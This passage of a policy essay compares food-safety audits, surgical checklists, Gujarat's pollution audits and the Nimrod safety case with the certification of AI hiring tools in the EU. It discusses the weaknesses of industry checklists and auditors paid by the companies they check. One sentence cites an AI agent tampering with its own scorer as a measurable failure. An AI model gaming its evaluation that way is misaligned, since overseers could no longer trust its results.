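The same year, FSIS proposed a new outcome requirement for raw chicken and turkey. It would have kept a product off the market if it contained Salmonella at or above a set level and at least one of the types most likely to make people ill. FSIS withdrew the proposal in April 2025 after many objections. Measuring the level was also difficult, because two methods of counting Salmonella gave variable results at the low levels typical of poultry (FSIS, 2024).

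### How far the comparison with AI goes

The audits closely resemble the certification of AI products. The seller of a ranking tool can choose and pay its certifier, and its customers may never read more than the certificate. The Jensen Farms problem could recur almost exactly under the draft of EN 18286, because the draft only recommends consulting the people a tool affects. An auditor could write on page one that the seller had consulted no disabled applicants and still record full conformity.

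A company that builds its tool on another developer's language model could use Supreme Beef's defence and say that the bias was already in the model. A rule on the finished tool's results avoids that argument only if the law clearly makes the seller responsible for components it bought.

The comparison is weaker for measurement. Food laboratories have agreed standard tests for particular substances and organisms. If one portion in 20 of a batch contains Salmonella, testing 60 portions gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Laboratories can still get different results (Supreme Beef's own tests on parallel samples found Salmonella in 7.5 per cent, when the government found it in 20.8), but they agree on what they are looking for. Two laboratories testing a ranking tool for bias might not choose the same measure of fairness.

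Food investigators can also trace harm to its source. In November 2008, CDC staff noticed that 13 Salmonella samples from patients in 12 states shared an unusual DNA pattern, which helped them recognise the peanut butter outbreak. When the same software wrongly rejects applicants in different states, no comparable marker links their cases.

AI failures that testers can define and count, such as an agent tampering with its own scorer, are more like food contamination, and a regulator could set limits for them. AI is easier to test than food in one respect, because a developer can run a ranking tool on thousands of test CVs and then sell the exact version it tested. A laboratory uses up the peanut butter it tests and learns little about next week's batch.

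## The argument against relying on industry checklists, premise by premise

Peanut Corporation of America's "superior" rating and the online shop that passed security scans with planted flaws both fit a general argument against relying on checklists that industry writes. It has four premises:

1. Companies that write a list favour items they already meet.
2. Authorities then accept the list as sufficient proof of compliance.
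3. The items are only weakly tied to harm.
4. Checkers paid by the companies they check miss failures or overlook them.

The conclusion is that a whole sector can be fully compliant and still unsafe.

### What the conclusion needs

The conclusion needs only some of the four premises: authorities must accept the list, and either its items or the checking must be weak. If the items have little to do with harm, companies can meet every one of them under careful auditors and still sell dangerous products. Even with excellent items, auditors who pass everyone will certify companies that don't meet them, and authorities that rely on certificates will treat those companies as compliant.

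The argument also applies to lists that industry didn't write. The US tax agency, a public body, probably made security worse by requiring staff to keep changing their passwords. Industry authorship matters because it makes weak items more likely and suggests where to look for them. The fact that companies wrote a list is a good reason to read its items closely, but it doesn't show that the items are bad.

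The argument also supports only the modest conclusion that a sector *can* be compliant and unsafe. How unsafe depends on how weak the items and the checking are, and the effects of the two weaknesses multiply. Suppose a list covers the faults in 40 of 100 unsafe ranking tools, and auditors find and report half of the faults it covers, so they catch 20 tools. Perfect auditing alone would raise that to 40, as would a list that covered 80 of the tools, and both changes together would raise it to 80. Reforming only the list or only the auditing may therefore achieve less than reformers expect.

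### Whether companies favour items they already meet

The main evidence for this premise is that large companies' internal policies often serve as first drafts of industry checklists. But big companies sometimes want strict rules, because these hurt smaller rivals more. Suppose a requirement costs every seller of hiring software €200,000 a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of €100 million and 20 per cent for one with sales of €1 million, so the larger company might vote for it.

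This objection shows that an industry-written list need not be lenient, but it doesn't refute most of the premise. A dominant company benefits most from items that it already meets and its rivals don't. A list full of such items would be strict and expensive to meet, but it wouldn't help anyone using the dominant company's product. One way to check for this is to ask which large companies would have failed the list on the day it came out, and what they had to change in their products to pass. If none would have failed, the list only records what they were already doing. That can still be useful if they were doing it well and smaller companies were not.

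The other objection is that outsiders don't know enough to write the items. This is partly true of the European AI standards, where a shortage of technical experts was a main cause of the delays. An outsider might demand a test that no laboratory can run, or one that engineers could easily game.

Reformers usually propose publishing drafts early and paying for public-interest seats on the committees. The EU already funds four public-interest organisations. Because the first draft has so much influence, the money would probably do the most good if it paid for someone who could write one. A consumer group that brings a finished clause on testing for disability bias is in a much better position than one that objects a year later that the clause is missing.

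Public drafts can also make a difference. The draft of EN 18286 failed its first vote, although nobody outside the national committees can say how much the public comments contributed. Publishing working drafts would let outsiders comment before the committee had settled the structure, but it might also make company engineers less candid in meetings.

### Whether authorities stop at the list

Defenders of harmonised standards can point out that the standards are not legally final. An authority can rebut the presumption of conformity for a particular product, and a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to the standard itself.

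How reassuring this is depends on how often either happens. Nobody can have rebutted the presumption for a high-risk ranking tool yet, because the duties don't apply until December 2027. A member state could already object to EN 18286, but that standard covers so little of what the tool does to applicants that the more important objections will have to wait for the companion standards.

Once there are rebuttals to count, the raw number will be hard to interpret. No rebuttals among 1,000 tools could mean that all the tools were good or that no official had investigated any of them. New York City's low count of complaints about hiring tools was ambiguous for the same reason. Dividing the number of rebuttals by the number of products an authority had tested by its own methods would give a more useful figure. Relying on the standard would look reasonable if an authority tested 200 randomly chosen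 conforming tools and found serious faults in two, but not if it found them in 40.

The AI Act's vagueness also makes the presumption hard to rebut. An official who thinks a tool's accuracy is not "appropriate" has to say what level would be. Companies most want a standard where the law is vague, which is also where an official will struggle to prove that a company following the standard broke the law.

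A formal objection is more powerful because it affects every company that uses the standard. But a rejected applicant or a charity can't make one and has to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

The obvious remedy is for authorities to test a random sample of conforming products each year and publish the results. Legislators could also let the presumption of conformity lapse after, say, five years unless the Commission renewed it based on those results. Companies value standards largely for the certainty they provide, and they would lose some of that certainty unless products made to the standard did well in the tests.

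### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

A surgical checklist is a famous counterexample to the premise that checklist items are weakly tied to harm. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, and researchers turned them into a list of 19 items. Surgical teams go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient, that the patient received antibiotics within the last hour, and that no sponge has been left inside.

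In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tried the list in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. After the hospitals introduced it, the death rate fell by almost half. The WHO estimated that using the list worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and thousands of hospitals adopted it.

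Ontario then provided a much larger test. The province announced that from July 2010 hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, and the hospitals adopted one within about two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after.

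| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients or operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65%, not significant |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82%, not significant |
| Introduction of the list | A local leader, staff training and a visit from the researchers | Public reporting, with no formal team training required |
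| Recorded use | All six safety steps that the researchers tracked: 34.2% → 56.7% of patients | Hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The margin of error runs from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. If the small fall was real and the checklist caused it, about 64 fewer people died in those three months, which would be a very good result for a one-page checklist. But the study had more than enough patients to detect a benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals, and the fall it found was much smaller.

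### Why the two studies disagree

Urbach and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without doing the work. In a Dutch hospital that had made the list compulsory, teams fully completed it in only 39 per cent of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. That comparison makes the checklist look more effective than it is, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the form. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* raises the same doubt in its headline and includes remarks from an editorial by Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health.

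Training is another possible explanation. Apart from the 2009 study, the studies that found large benefits tested a checklist combined with extensive team training, or a much longer checklist that covered care from before surgery until patients went home. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but each hospital decided what to teach.

The third explanation is that the early results overstated the benefit. People often work more carefully when they know that researchers are watching, and hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it. The 2009 study had no comparison group, and its death rates are based on fewer than 100 deaths in total. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the operating room did not explain the fall in complications, but the staff knew about the study even when no observer was present.

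In the 2009 study, complications fell at two hospitals where the share of patients receiving all six tracked steps hardly changed. At one, in a rich country, teams were already completing all six steps for 94 per cent of patients, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. At the other, in a poorer country, teams did not complete all six steps for any patient before or after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent. Better use of antibiotics probably explains the drop at the second hospital, where the share of patients who got them correctly rose from 30 to 96 per cent and infections fell sharply. The drop at the first is harder to explain by the six steps. None of the eight hospitals in the study had held formal team briefings before, so perhaps talking as a team helped more than completing the checklist items.

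Later evidence is mixed. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* includes a study of Scotland by Ramsay and colleagues, in which deaths after surgery fell by 36.6 per cent. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general trend is a less likely cause. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and other parts of the programme may explain some of the fall. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, and its title seems an accurate summary of the evidence.

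So the premise about weak items is not true of every checklist, and critics have to establish it for each one. The surgical list had advantages over most AI lists. Doctors already knew that timely antibiotics prevent infections, the people using the list could fix the problem themselves, and hospitals record deaths. The insurance figures for Cyber Essentials suggest that basic security controls may share some of these advantages, but a requirement that the seller of a ranking tool "review risks to disabled applicants" has none of them.

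Ontario's experience is still a warning to any regulator that measures success by completed checklists. Nearly all the checklists were completed, but patients did only about as well as they had before the policy.

The remedy is to test whether a list reduces the harm it is meant to prevent before making it compulsory everywhere. Urbach and colleagues point out that nobody had run a randomised trial of the surgical checklist, although researchers could have assigned whole hospitals at random. An AI regulator introducing a new item could make it compulsory for a random half of sellers in the first year, run every seller's tool on the same secret set of CVs, and drop the item if the two halves did equally well. This would delay a useful item for half the market, but it would also prevent sellers from spending years on items that don't work.

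### How Gujarat's pollution audits worked

The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they check comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have needed a yearly environmental audit from an outside firm, which measures pollutants on three visits and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The rules included strong safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while measuring the pollution properly would have cost around $800 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

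Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
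- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the backchecks best earned half as much again per audit as the least accurate ones.

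The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the researchers ran backchecks there too, without warning the auditors.

### What the auditors reported and what the plants did

Under the old system, the audit reports were largely made up. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit, while the backchecks found that 59 per cent were above it. Auditors also reported 73 per cent of plants as between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the backchecks found only 19 per cent in that range. Inventing a reading just under the limit was convenient because the plant passed without its pollution looking suspiciously low.

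Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new system cut that by 80 per cent, to about 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the old system's problem was mostly its incentives.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which the researchers belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. Most of the fall was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations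 when the researchers capped the highest readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, but many of them were still over it. Although the rivers were getting cleaner, someone looking only at the compliance rate would have concluded that the reform had failed.

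### What the experiment says about paid checkers

A reputation can keep an auditor honest only if the people choosing the auditor want the truth, as the customers of kosher certifiers do. Gujarat's auditors had a reputation and a licence to protect, which is the usual defence of paid auditors. But the plants were looking for lenient auditors, so a reputation for honesty would have lost an auditor business.

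A better objection is that Gujarat may be unusual. Everyone involved already thought the old audits were unreliable, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries. A certification firm with offices in 50 countries also has more to lose from a scandal than a local laboratory. Still, well-known firms passed Peanut Corporation of America and Target.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor on a generous flat fee could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor whose readings were checked would still gain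 from being lenient if plants could choose whom to hire.

India has since copied some of the package. Gujarat changed its rules in 2015, and software now assigns auditors at random across the state while plants pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL. National rules followed in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that they assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing projects in which they have a financial or family interest. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees, so that the audited company doesn't pay its auditor directly. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* finds gaps in transparency and in who has authority over what.

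An AI regulator could use the whole package for audits that measure something. A second laboratory could repeat one in five bias audits of ranking tools, using the same version of the software. This should be easier than rechecking a chimney, whose emissions change from day to day, because a saved copy of the software stays the same. Backchecks would work less well for management-system audits, because two honest auditors can disagree about whether a risk review was thorough. The EU lets sellers of hiring tools assess themselves, so there is no auditor to reassign until legislators require one. In the meantime, an authority could backcheck the sellers' own figures.

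### Safety cases as an alternative

All these remedies try to improve the checklist. The main alternative is to instead require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe for a particular use. British regulators have long asked for safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and railways, and some AI researchers want developers to produce one before they release a powerful model.

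For the ranking tool, the main claim might be that it rarely places well-qualified disabled applicants below weaker ones when employers use it for office jobs. The seller would have to break this into smaller claims and support each one, perhaps by showing that gaps in a CV due to illness don't lower the score, that the test CVs resemble those of real applicants, and that recruiters can't change a setting that undoes the result. The seller would also have to state the argument's limits, for instance that nobody had tested the tool on applications for manual work.

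A safety case addresses the premise about weak items by making the seller responsible for the whole argument. The seller can't excuse a missing test by saying that the list didn't require it. A safety case can also cover a new kind of system years before a committee finishes a standard. This is a big advantage for AI, since a product may be obsolete before the standard is finished.

But a safety case takes far more expertise to review than a checklist. A junior inspector can tell whether a document exists, whereas finding the flaw in an argument about test data takes someone nearly as expert as the person who wrote it. Two sellers can also argue for different limits, which makes their products hard to compare. And whoever writes the safety case still has an interest in its conclusion.

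### The Nimrod safety case

In 2005, for example, a safety case for the RAF's Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane, concluded that the aircraft was safe. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, later described the aircraft's safety case in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He wrote that the military had outsourced all the work on it to the aircraft's manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the planes had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The safety case did not properly deal with 40 per cent of the risks, including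 the one that destroyed the aircraft.

The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That assumption turned writing the safety case into a paperwork and "tick-box" exercise, a description that Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes. Neither haste nor a tiny budget explains the result, because the case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's findings as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

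The seller of a ranking tool could make the same mistake even more easily by pointing to five years on the market without a serious complaint. People notice a burning aircraft, but rejected applicants rarely learn that software ranked them, so the lack of complaints would prove very little.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults across military safety cases. The cases were too long, gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and set out to prove that equipment was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. Auditors checked the process but not the substance. An earlier public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard a similar complaint from a former railway inspector, who said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

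### Making a safety case harder to fake

Haddon-Cave thought the military should keep using safety cases, which he called "invaluable". The inquiry found that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" to remind authors to manage risk rather than assume safety. He also said they should be short and easy to understand, and that frontline crews and engineers should have a major role in writing them.

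He also wanted the military to write them itself instead of paying industry to do it. This advice transfers badly to AI. The RAF had good reason to want its own crews to survive, so working in-house gave the job to people who cared whether the answer was right. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants would already be doing the work in-house, but the people at risk are strangers applying to other companies. Its engineers should write the case because they know the tool best, but someone who represents the applicants' interests has to challenge it.

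Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whom Haddon-Cave cites, argues that a good safety case needs one person who can build the argument and another who can challenge its assumptions. Too often, he says, the challenger is missing. To supply one, a central fund could pay reviewers and a regulator could assign them at random, on the model of the Gujarat reforms.

The regulator could also test the reviewers, as researchers tested the payment-card scanners. It could take a sound safety case for a ranking tool, plant a serious flaw in it, such as a set of test CVs with none from disabled applicants, and send it out with the genuine ones. If most reviewers approved it, the regulator would learn, before anyone got hurt, that its safety cases had become a formality.
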